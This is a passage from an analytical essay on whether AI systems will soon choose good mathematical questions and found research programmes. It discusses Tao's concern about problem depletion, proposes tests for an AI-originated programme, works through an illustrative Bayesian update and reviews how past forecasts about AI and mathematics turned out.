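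A developer could try to measure connections directly by giving the solver one new result at a time and counting how many more problems it can then solve. Testing each of the 372 groups on 100 other problems would take 37,200 attempts, about nine times the number of problems OpenAI tried. That seems affordable for a large company. Some of the October manuscripts depend on each other. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them because a sign error in one undermined the other two.

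Such a test would have serious faults. It would reward answers that help with problems people have already listed, so it would partly copy the taste of whoever made the list. A very strong solver might also solve the listed problems without help, which would make even a deep result look useless. Worse, the test can't assess a question that nobody has answered, and more than 3,600 of OpenAI's 4,000 problems have no published answer. A system that kept only questions it could answer would have dropped the Riemann hypothesis, which led to a great deal of mathematics in the 167 years before anyone proved it.

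People could do the recognising instead, but they are slow. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports that Tao said in March that AI had reduced the cost of generating ideas to "almost zero" and that evaluating thousands of them was now the bottleneck. Kiến Thức's *Nhà toán học hàng đầu phải giấu ý tưởng vì sợ AI* reports that by the autumn, AI had settled about a dozen questions in his own areas, and he hadn't had time to read all the proofs.

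### Tao's argument that good problems are running out

Tao set out his argument in a thread on 8 September 2026, the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Willison (2026) quotes the thread's opening claim that good open problems are now "being mined in a non-renewable fashion" and could become scarce.

Mathematics has infinitely many questions, but Tao is talking about the fruitful ones. His argument depends on the idea that difficulty helps people find them. If good mathematicians keep failing at a problem, they may be missing an idea that would be useful elsewhere. Gowers gave this reason for working on the bounds for R(k).

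In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes inventing some definitions and then using one of them to settle a well-known conjecture. He thinks the definitions were the real innovation, but the conjecture made his reputation. He writes that solving a big conjecture used to be a kind of "cryptographic proof" that someone had found a new concept, but that it no longer is. He quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who says that finding the right definitions depends on detecting problems that can't be solved without a new concept. If a model can settle such problems by long calculation, their difficulty for people is a much weaker sign that there is a new concept to find.

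Tao next claims that AI has flattened the differences in difficulty across many areas of mathematics. AI still can't solve some problems, because there is no limit to how hard a problem can be, but no clear boundary separates these from the ones it can solve. A mathematician choosing a problem today can't easily tell whether it needs years of thought or an afternoon with a chatbot.

He argues that nobody can draw this boundary because the technology is changing quickly and AI companies don't disclose their failures or explain how they reached their solutions. The complaint about failures was fair when he made it. In August, OpenAI announced ten results that cost under $2,000 each, and Willison noted that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

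Disclosure has since improved somewhat. In October OpenAI gave the number of problems it had tried, but withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem (Engadget, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Google DeepMind had already reported totals for its Erdős problems and for its 492 conjectures about integer sequences, 44 of which its system proved (Clark, 2026, *Mathematicians will soon be out of a job*). Mathematicians can't learn from totals alone which kinds of problem the systems failed to solve, and knowing that would help to restore the boundary.

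Tao concludes that identifying promising problems is now the scarce resource. He adds that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it before the original project has matured. Mathematicians therefore have a reason to hide their best research directions, and doing so would reverse centuries of open science.

In Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions*, Tao describes how a young mathematician, Stadlmann, published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers, and several AI companies announced numerically stronger results within days. Tao was relieved that she had published before the problem was "contaminated". In Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, Tristan Buckmaster, who was himself in dispute with OpenAI, said that the October release had wiped out the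 research programmes of many early-career mathematicians, and that people might talk less about their work. Kiến Thức reports that some mathematicians have already begun to share less. Nobody seems to have counted them, so the extent of the secrecy is unclear.

Mathematicians may partly regain difficulty as a guide to choosing questions. Quanta Magazine recounts that when Thomas Bloom built his list of Erdős problems, he hoped modern techniques would clear away the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". AI could do this. If laboratories published the problems their best models had failed on, mathematicians could see with little effort which problems are still difficult. That information would go out of date quickly, though, and a researcher who picks a problem because this year's model failed on it may find that next year's model solves it before the research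 is finished.

### How many new questions an answer leads to

Good problems run out only if people solve them faster than they find new ones. Suppose that each solution leads, on average, to q new good problems. Solving n problems then changes the total number available by

n(q − 1)

so the stock grows if q is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Nobody has measured q, and it probably varies a lot between fields. But most of the disagreement about depletion comes down to whether AI solutions have a lower q than human ones.

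In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026) gives an example of a human solution that was clearly very valuable for further research. He had spent years on a problem that Maryna Viazovska then solved, for which she won the Fields Medal. Her solution opened up many lines of work that he could contribute to. Cohn describes lists of open problems as invitations. Whoever accepts one benefits from the community's guidance, and in return explains the solution and poses further problems where possible.

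A proof that nobody understands is unlikely to have this effect, whoever wrote it. Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture. Other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully, and even if it is valid, it has had much less influence than such a proof should. Cohn says that AI solutions may contain important new ideas but are often cryptic and needlessly complicated.

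The time people have for reading could therefore matter more than the quality of the results. Suppose mathematicians can properly study only 40 of OpenAI's 372 groups, and each of those leads to two good questions. That makes 80 new questions for 372 solutions, so q is about 0.2, even though every result they studied led to good questions.

Cohn also argues that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. When non-mathematicians ask a mathematical question, he says, the answer to a different question would often help them more. This is a good objection to attempting everything and sorting the answers afterwards, because sorting also takes understanding. It doesn't show that an AI system couldn't have that understanding. But Cohn says that AI knowledge will have enormous gaps, as human knowledge does, so a system would still have to decide which gaps were worth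 filling.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published on 11 September, Tao (2026) and 24 other Fields medallists declare that AI companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark is "detrimental" to mathematics. Solving problems, they write, is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy fertile ground. They compare famous problems to lighthouses, which let people measure how well they understand the surrounding landscape. Thurston made much the same point about understanding decades earlier. The newer claim is that solving problems is no longer a reliable proxy, because a solution used to be a sure sign of new insight and AI can now produce one without it.

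The signatories acknowledge that AI could speed up real mathematical study. They object to the goal that companies are pursuing, so their objection gives little reason to think that AI cannot choose good questions.

The Indian Express reports that Tao, in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October called "Math 2.0", said that "further blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was now actively harmful. He argued that failed attempts and partial progress can teach people more than the final solution does. According to Kenh14's summary, solving a problem used to involve reading, talking to colleagues, sharing intermediate results and guiding students, and this work suggested the next questions. Tao proposes Math 2.0 as a way to keep that benefit, with AI also helping people develop methods, formulate research questions and explain difficult proofs.

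The human work that followed the unit distance result is the best evidence that an AI solution can have a high q. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also says that the result has inspired further work in both fields. But the problem was unusually famous, and mathematicians quickly published a readable version of the proof. Few of the October results are likely to get that much attention.

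Mathematicians disagree about what will happen to the rest. According to OKDiario's *Los matemáticos avisan*, Timothy Gowers expects enormous progress that the community can't absorb, leaving an archive of nearly forgotten results. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto imagines a library of proofs and guides that raises new questions for people to pursue. Gowers's prediction seems more likely while AI systems remain much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, but Litt's becomes more plausible if their explanations improve.

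### Could mathematics simply get bigger?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote *Math after AI* before Tao's thread, but it partly answers it. He thinks mathematicians came to prize open problems because solving one is the easiest way to show you have done something new and interesting. They have prized other things in the past. In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians won jobs in equation-solving duels, so they kept methods such as the formula for cubic equations secret. Mathematics later became much more open, which suggests a new period of secrecy needn't be permanent if universities and journals change what they reward.

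Barak writes that anyone who believes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems or building theories is "bound to be disappointed". He also thinks AI can make its results understandable through better abstractions, the way an undergraduate course now compresses thousands of years of science. This would raise q, but he gives no evidence that current systems are good at finding such abstractions.

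In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) describe a rapidly expanding mathematical landscape that mathematicians can use AI to explore. They expect AI to uncover a large amount of very interesting mathematics in the near future, which would provide plenty of material for new questions. They say people will still have to formulate and prioritise the questions even if AI does most of the research, though they accept that AI may eventually become better at this too.

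A bigger landscape addresses only part of Tao's worry. He thinks people are losing the ability to tell where the promising questions are, and having more places to look could make that worse. In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, he compares the new abundance of proofs to the flood of data that followed cheap gene sequencing. The comparison is somewhat encouraging, because geneticists did not run out of questions. But it isn't exact, because a genome gives people new material to ask about, while a proof mainly settles a question they already had and gives them even less to ask about if nobody reads it.

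### Breadth and depth

Tao has also observed that AI companies now work through whole lists of problems, while a human mathematician usually pursues a few questions in depth. In February 2026 he told Matteo Wong, in *The Edge of Mathematics*, that AI was very good at going through the "long tail" of obscure Erdős problems and solving the easiest, a style he called very different from a human's. In March he told Patel that AI excels at breadth and people at depth. At the time, AI tools solved perhaps 1–2% of the problems they tried, but companies could try so many that the total was impressive. He has also predicted an "industrial mathematics" in which large teams use AI to do broader but shallower research, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*.

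Some of this difference reflects how people use the systems. Running one prompt on each of 4,000 problems is a choice that suits a company wanting to test or advertise a model. Mathematicians have to specialise because nobody could make a serious attempt at 4,000 problems in a lifetime.

Companies can use AI intensively on one problem. OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes equations used about 100 years of agent time, and the Riemann proof took weeks of sustained work. By November, the claim that AI was good only at breadth was clearly out of date for posed problems.

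A person who spends years in one area without a fixed target changes the question, notices what keeps going wrong and sometimes ends up studying something else. Current AI systems have done badly at this in the few tests available. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up on their first ideas too soon, and PatternMiner needed people to redirect its search. Both systems had permission to explore further, so they seem to have lacked the ability. The tests were small, however, and longer training on open-ended work might fix the problem fairly quickly.

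### What this means for when AI starts its own programmes

If easy problem-solving can replace taste in choosing questions, AI could soon start its own research programmes, because solving problems already takes little effort and is getting easier. The date would depend on when someone automates recognising which answers are important. Until then, people would still choose the founding questions.

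Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July and then joined OpenAI's safety team. He said in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that AI would "very shortly" be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians currently do. That presumably includes choosing questions, although he didn't mention it separately in that remark. Many of the more than 20 mathematicians interviewed for the article expected AI to complement their work, at least in the near future.

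Tao's argument has mixed implications for the forecast date. If mathematicians hide their best directions, developers will have fewer recent examples for teaching a model what a promising direction looks like. Mathematicians who can't keep up with the answers may also have little time to work on questions a machine poses.

A shortage of good posed problems would give AI companies a strong reason to build systems that find their own. On 11 October, eight Chinese institutions launched an alliance that plans to develop specialised models to generate conjectures, among other things, The Indian Express reports. The alliance aims to involve more than 1,000 scientists. If human mathematicians also posed fewer problems in public, AI systems would account for a larger share of new questions even if they got no better at asking them.

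Math 2.0 would probably delay AI-originated programmes by design, since people would use AI to develop questions but would still choose the questions themselves. Barak expects AI to pose problems and build theories, but he also warns against replacing human researchers with "artificial scholarly communities" any time soon. He notes that G. H. Hardy thought in 1940 that number theory had no warlike use, yet it later became the basis of public-key cryptography. Because such benefits are unpredictable and slow to arrive, Barak says, nobody could confirm in the near future that the artificial communities were doing as well as human researchers. An AI system could start a good programme in 2027, and mathematicians might not be sure it was good until well into the 2030s.

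## The two forecasts and what would tell them apart

A forecast about AI-originated research programmes is useful only if people can later agree on whether it came true. Agreement is difficult when phrases like "AI can do mathematics" mean different things to different people.

### Turning "AI can do mathematics" into precise claims

In his August 2026 essay, Tao offers a template for making such claims precise, the AI Capability Conjecture. It predicts only that AI will soon manage some kind of research-level mathematics, and it leaves eight details blank: the date, the tools, the expense, the amount of human supervision, the tasks, the fields, the success rate and the quality of the results. Just three options for each blank would give 3⁸ = 6,561 different claims, so two people arguing about whether AI can do mathematics may be discussing different ones.

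One well-known bet specifies most of the missing details. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms of Besiroglu's wager with the mathematician Daniel Litt. Besiroglu wins if the best models of March 2030 can autonomously write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, was publishing in 2025. The table compares the wager with First Proof's second batch and with the claim that matters most here.

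| Blank | First Proof's second batch | Litt's wager | An AI-originated programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2026 | March 2030 | End of 2028 |
| AI tools | Four systems using public models | The best models | Any |
| Expense | Tens to hundreds of dollars per problem | Up to $100,000 of computing per paper | Any |
| Supervision | None | No detailed mathematical guidance | At most a general aim |
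| Task | Prove a result that someone else chose | Write a paper of novel research | Choose a question or concept that starts a programme |
| Field | Many | Number theory | Any |
| Success rate | 7 of 10 problems, by at least one system | Repeatable | Once |
| Quality | At most minor revisions needed | *Annals* standard | Others build on it |

These claims can't be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong. The Riemann proof, for example, was much harder than anything in First Proof but took far more supervision.

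Litt judges his own bet with Besiroglu. One lucky paper would not win it for Besiroglu, although Litt wrote that an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis probably should. Alpöge's proof doesn't clearly qualify because he chose the approach and guided the model. Litt accepted three-to-one odds, which implied a 25% chance that Besiroglu would win. In an interview with Epoch AI, apparently before the main results of 2026, Litt said 25% now felt "a little bit low".

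He had also come to think that the wager was "a very poor proxy" for the question he and Besiroglu had been discussing, whether models would have an absolute advantage over top mathematicians. He pointed out that some people publish an *Annals* paper every year and still couldn't do everything he could, though he had published only one in total. A model might similarly write excellent papers in a few styles and leave plenty of other mathematics to people.

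The wager is an even worse proxy for problem selection. A system could win it by repeatedly solving famous problems that people had posed, without producing a good question of its own.

### Four tests for an AI-originated programme

A definition that a third party could apply needs at least four tests:

1. No prompt or list contained the founding question or concept.
2. The system chose it over alternatives.
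3. Independent mathematicians built on it.
4. The work continued beyond the first result.

To check where the question came from, an outsider would need the project's full logs, including every prompt and every document the system read. A general aim such as "understand the primes better" would be acceptable, but a more detailed prompt might suggest the question without stating it. To test for this, the outsider could give the same prompt to several specialists who didn't know the result. If most of them wrote down the system's question, the prompt had more or less supplied it.

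The logs also need to record the choice of question before anyone knows how it will turn out. Otherwise, a company could run 1,000 copies of a model, each on a different question, wait two years and publicise the one that did well. The company would then have chosen the question itself, in hindsight. It should therefore disclose every run, which would be a big change from October, when OpenAI withheld its prompts.

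To test whether others built on the work, Litt suggests waiting five years and counting the new results that use an idea. His example of an idea that would pass is the polynomial method, which came from the proof of a conjecture over finite fields and has been very influential. Counting papers will become less informative because AI systems could write hundreds of follow-ups to anything. It would be better to count research groups that have no ties to the developer and have chosen to work on the subject. Tao describes acceptance by the community as a process that authors and their tools cannot optimise by themselves, which makes it slow but hard to fake.

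The last test needs a threshold, such as work by three independent groups, some of it begun at least a year after the first result. A programme would then have to start by about the end of 2027 to qualify by the end of 2028. Litt's five-year standard would provide better evidence, but nobody could apply it to a new programme until the 2030s.

### Three borderline cases

Human researchers took less than a week to adapt the technique in an OpenAI model's unit distance proof and disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. But Erdős had posed the unit distance problem, and OpenAI had given it to the model.

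One could reply that the founding concept was the technique, which the model found itself. That's fair, because the polynomial method also came from work on someone else's conjecture, and mathematicians don't hold that against it. A reasonable rule would be to count a technique if the system also identified it as worth developing, for instance by proposing other uses and pursuing one. In the unit distance case, people seem to have taken that step, so the result doesn't qualify.

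In the Riemann proof, a model completed a person's strategy. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, Alpöge told CNN Türk after graduating in 2014 that his dream was to solve the hypothesis, so the choice of question was clearly his. The main concept is harder to attribute, because his ideas led him and Claude to chains of theta lifts, but Claude proposed the chains' surprising length.

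The concept may well be new. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a stepping stone to the full hypothesis, but at first glance he thought Alpöge and Claude's proof was completely different, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. If a field grows up around these chains, a person and a model will have started it together, so it should count neither as AI-originated nor as evidence that AI contributes nothing to new concepts.

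A model can also state a conjecture while solving something else. The agent in *Moonshine*, which began with the Jacobian conjecture and formulated a new one about neural networks, comes close to doing this. Nobody had supplied the new conjecture, so it passes the test of origin. Whether the system chose it depends on what the system did next. A model that mentions a conjecture in passing and returns to its task has produced a question but not selected it. If a mathematician later finds that remark in a log and builds a field on it, the mathematician made the choice, much as people did with the murmurations of elliptic curves. The case for AI origination would be much stronger if the system had put its assigned task aside to work on the conjecture.

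### What each account predicts

None of the accounts comes with dates, so the following predictions are only the most natural readings of them.

If the extended verifiability forecast is right, at least one programme should pass all four tests by the end of 2028. By the early 2030s, several in unrelated fields should have passed, and mathematicians should routinely take up questions that AI systems chose.

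The strict forecast is that by 2028 AI will solve most posed problems that experts can solve, and will choose good lemmas along the way, but will not have founded a research programme. The gap between solving problems and choosing research questions should still exist in the early 2030s unless someone finds a proxy for a question's worth that stays reliable when a system optimises for it. If someone does, the gap should close quickly, because developers could then train models to choose questions much as they train them to write proofs.

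The accounts based on taste and tacit knowledge also predict no qualifying programme by 2028 and a gap in most fields in the early 2030s. Where the missing knowledge is tacit, closing the gap would require access to unwritten practice, not just a better proxy. Litt described such practice to Epoch AI, saying that mathematicians "make friends with" a new object by playing with it and working out examples and special cases. He mentioned the Gestalten, a new kind of space for which Peter Scholze is developing a theory. Models could look up the paper, he said, but they couldn't get to know the objects this way unless a developer trained a new model. Systems with lasting memories might overcome this, probably gradually and one field at a time.

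The strict forecast and the taste account predict mostly the same outcomes but differ on what would change them. If AI is still poor at choosing questions in 2029, that will be consistent with both.

### An illustrative update

A small calculation makes the problem clearer. Suppose that someone gives the three hypotheses a probability of one third each. They also think that the chance of a qualifying programme by the end of 2028 is 0.60 if the extended forecast is right, 0.15 if the strict one is, and 0.10 if the account based on taste and tacit knowledge is. All of these numbers are invented. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis H after an observation E:

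P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) ÷ P(E)

The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel. If a programme appears, the probability of the extended forecast becomes 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.15 + 0.10), or about 0.71. If none appears, it becomes 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.85 + 0.90), or about 0.19.

| Hypothesis | At the start | If a programme appears | If none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended verifiability | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
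| Strict verifiability | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Taste and tacit knowledge | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.42 |

Either outcome would be strong evidence for or against the extended forecast. But if no programme appears, the taste and strict verifiability hypotheses, which started with equal probabilities, end up at 0.42 and 0.40. The observation favours taste by a factor of only 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or 1.06.

The calculation also depends on how quickly mathematicians recognise new programmes. Suppose half of the programmes that would have counted by 2028 pass the tests only later. All three chances are then halved, and if nothing has qualified by the end of 2028, the extended forecast falls to 0.27 instead of 0.19. Slow recognition would therefore make an empty list weaker evidence against that forecast.

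### Separating a missing proxy from missing practice

An experiment could do much more to separate the strict forecast from the taste account. A developer would train one copy of a model to predict which old questions proved fruitful, using only published statements and their later outcomes. The developer would train a second copy of the same model on records of mathematical practice, such as abandoned approaches, with the later outcomes removed. Both copies would then choose questions in the same field, and specialists would assess the choices without knowing where they came from.

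Suppose that the training on outcomes has a 0.7 chance of helping on the strict account and the records of practice have a 0.3 chance, and that these numbers are reversed on the taste account. If the two effects are independent, the probability that only the training on outcomes helps is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 on the strict account and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 on the taste account. These numbers are invented too, but this result would favor the strict account by a factor of more than five, which is much more informative than a factor of 1.06.

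The experiment would have weaknesses. Even with the final outcomes removed, a record of abandoned approaches shows what failed, so it provides some of the fast feedback that the strict account says is missing. Specialists' assessments are also a proxy, so the developer would have to check some of them against what happened to the questions several years later.

The order in which AI becomes good at choosing questions in different fields could provide evidence without an experiment. The strict account predicts that this will happen first in fields where a computer can quickly test what a question leads to, such as parts of graph theory. The tacit-knowledge account predicts that it will happen first in fields that rely heavily on written documents, such as the algebraic ones Thurston had in mind. So far, AI's progress in solving problems has looked more like what the strict account predicts.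 Litt found models strong on inequalities, where they could explore examples by writing code, and much weaker in algebraic geometry. Nobody yet knows whether progress in choosing questions will follow the same order.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Many recent predictions about AI and mathematics were too cautious. This table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome so far |
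|---|---|---|
| Gowers, 2000 | A short golden age with computers as helpers, then a complete change in research within a century | Some mathematicians say the golden age has begun |
| Tao, 2023 | AI will be a trustworthy co-author by 2026, if people use it correctly | Tao is pleased with this one |
| Litt, apparently before the main results of 2026 | 15% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within ten years | Proved in November 2026, with AI |
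| Tao, March 2026 | Human–AI hybrids will dominate mathematics "for a lot longer" | Fits the Riemann proof; no end date to check |
| Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis will last until the 2040s | Proved four months later |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 10% chance that another Millennium problem will fall by the end of the year | Riemann proof checked in Lean; no prize yet |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Open |
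| Tao, October 2026 | An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis around or before 2050 | Proved a month later |

According to Understanding AI, the Forecasting Research Institute collected the 10% estimate from superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. One result isn't enough to call the estimate a serious error, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The International Business Times reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award the prize, so a forecaster who defined "solved" by the prize could still claim to be right.

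Mowshowitz notes that forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had come down from the 2040s to about 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement of the proof. He adds that many users don't keep their predictions up to date, so they probably expected a somewhat earlier date.

Understanding AI says Tao speculated in October that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, while Hindustan Times says "by 2050". The proof came the next month, which technically fits the second version but is much earlier than "by 2050" usually implies. In March, he had come closer to describing the eventual solution when he told Patel that he could imagine such a problem being solved by "smart humans assisted by extremely powerful AI tools".

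Tao has also predicted the scale of AI's work well. Before the results of 2026, he said in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within a few years AI would work through thousands of conjectures and solve a few high-profile ones. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems for its October release, but published results on only hundreds of them.

Gowers and Tao seem to disagree about how long people will remain useful partners. Gowers predicted in 2000 that a golden age of this kind was "unlikely to last for long". A team at Carnegie Mellon University wrote in April 2026 that this golden age was beginning. According to The Decoder, Gowers has since reported that GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved, at the first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. Tao told Patel that within a decade AI might do much of what fills mathematicians' papers today, but that mathematicians would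 find this hadn't been the most important part of their work. He thought that replacing them would take further breakthroughs, which makes the timing hard to predict. The phrases "for long" and "a lot longer" are too vague to settle the disagreement.

In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI gives March 2028 as a target date for its own work on AI. Meeting that target would not show that AI had originated a research programme in mathematics, particularly if people still set the research priorities, as OpenAI says they do now.

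### Does underestimating AI at solving mean underestimating it at choosing?

Litt's changing views are a good reason to think so, because he is a careful observer who tries not to change his standards as AI improves. He told Epoch AI that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would presumably need objects and theories that didn't yet exist, and that he hadn't seen "sparks" of some of what good research requires. He predicted that AI would solve no Millennium problem autonomously within ten years. In February 2026, two companies' systems together solved as many as eight of First Proof's first ten problems, at least partially. Litt said this was better than he had expected (Howlett, *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, 2026). In an essay on those results, he wrote that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer" (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution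 in Math Has Arrived*, 2026).

People now say that AI will be slow to choose good questions because it has few new ideas, lacks experience with mathematical objects and can't build on partial progress. Similar reasons led people to expect much slower progress on hard problems than there has been, so we should probably trust them less here too.

Forecasting world events is a second example. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company writes that he used to doubt that language models could compete with the best people, partly because the models lack the tacit knowledge people gain by living. He now thinks this kind of judgement matters less than he had believed, because people often use it in place of analysis that would take them too long. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*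 reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time. Developers can see which changes improve these systems by giving them snapshots of old data and rerunning them on past questions, and they could try the same with old mathematical questions. If taste is also partly a substitute for slow analysis, a fast system may need less of it.

The argument on the other side is that these successes all came on problems with definite answers. Forecasting questions usually resolve within months, and a proof is right or wrong. The strict forecast predicts rapid progress on both, so it can explain every one of these surprises without any change to its prediction about choosing questions. An observation that all three hypotheses predict equally well does not change their relative probabilities.

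People may also overestimate or underestimate how hard a task is for a machine. Contributors to FrontierMath rated their problems for the background, execution and creativity they required. Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Litt that a Gemini model did worse on problems that required more background or execution, but that its scores had no correlation with the creativity ratings. A task that people consider creative may therefore be fairly easy for a model. By the same reasoning, a task that experienced mathematicians do almost without thinking, such as losing interest in a dull question, could be hard for one.

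Forecasters can also overcorrect. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, a prediction market's estimate of the chance that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the rise an overreaction.

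On balance, the record is a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI won't choose good questions for decades, and to give the extended forecast somewhat more weight than it would have deserved in 2025. It is much weaker evidence about whether the date is 2028 or 2035. Almost all the forecasts tested so far are about solving problems, and there is no comparable record for predictions about which questions AI will ask.
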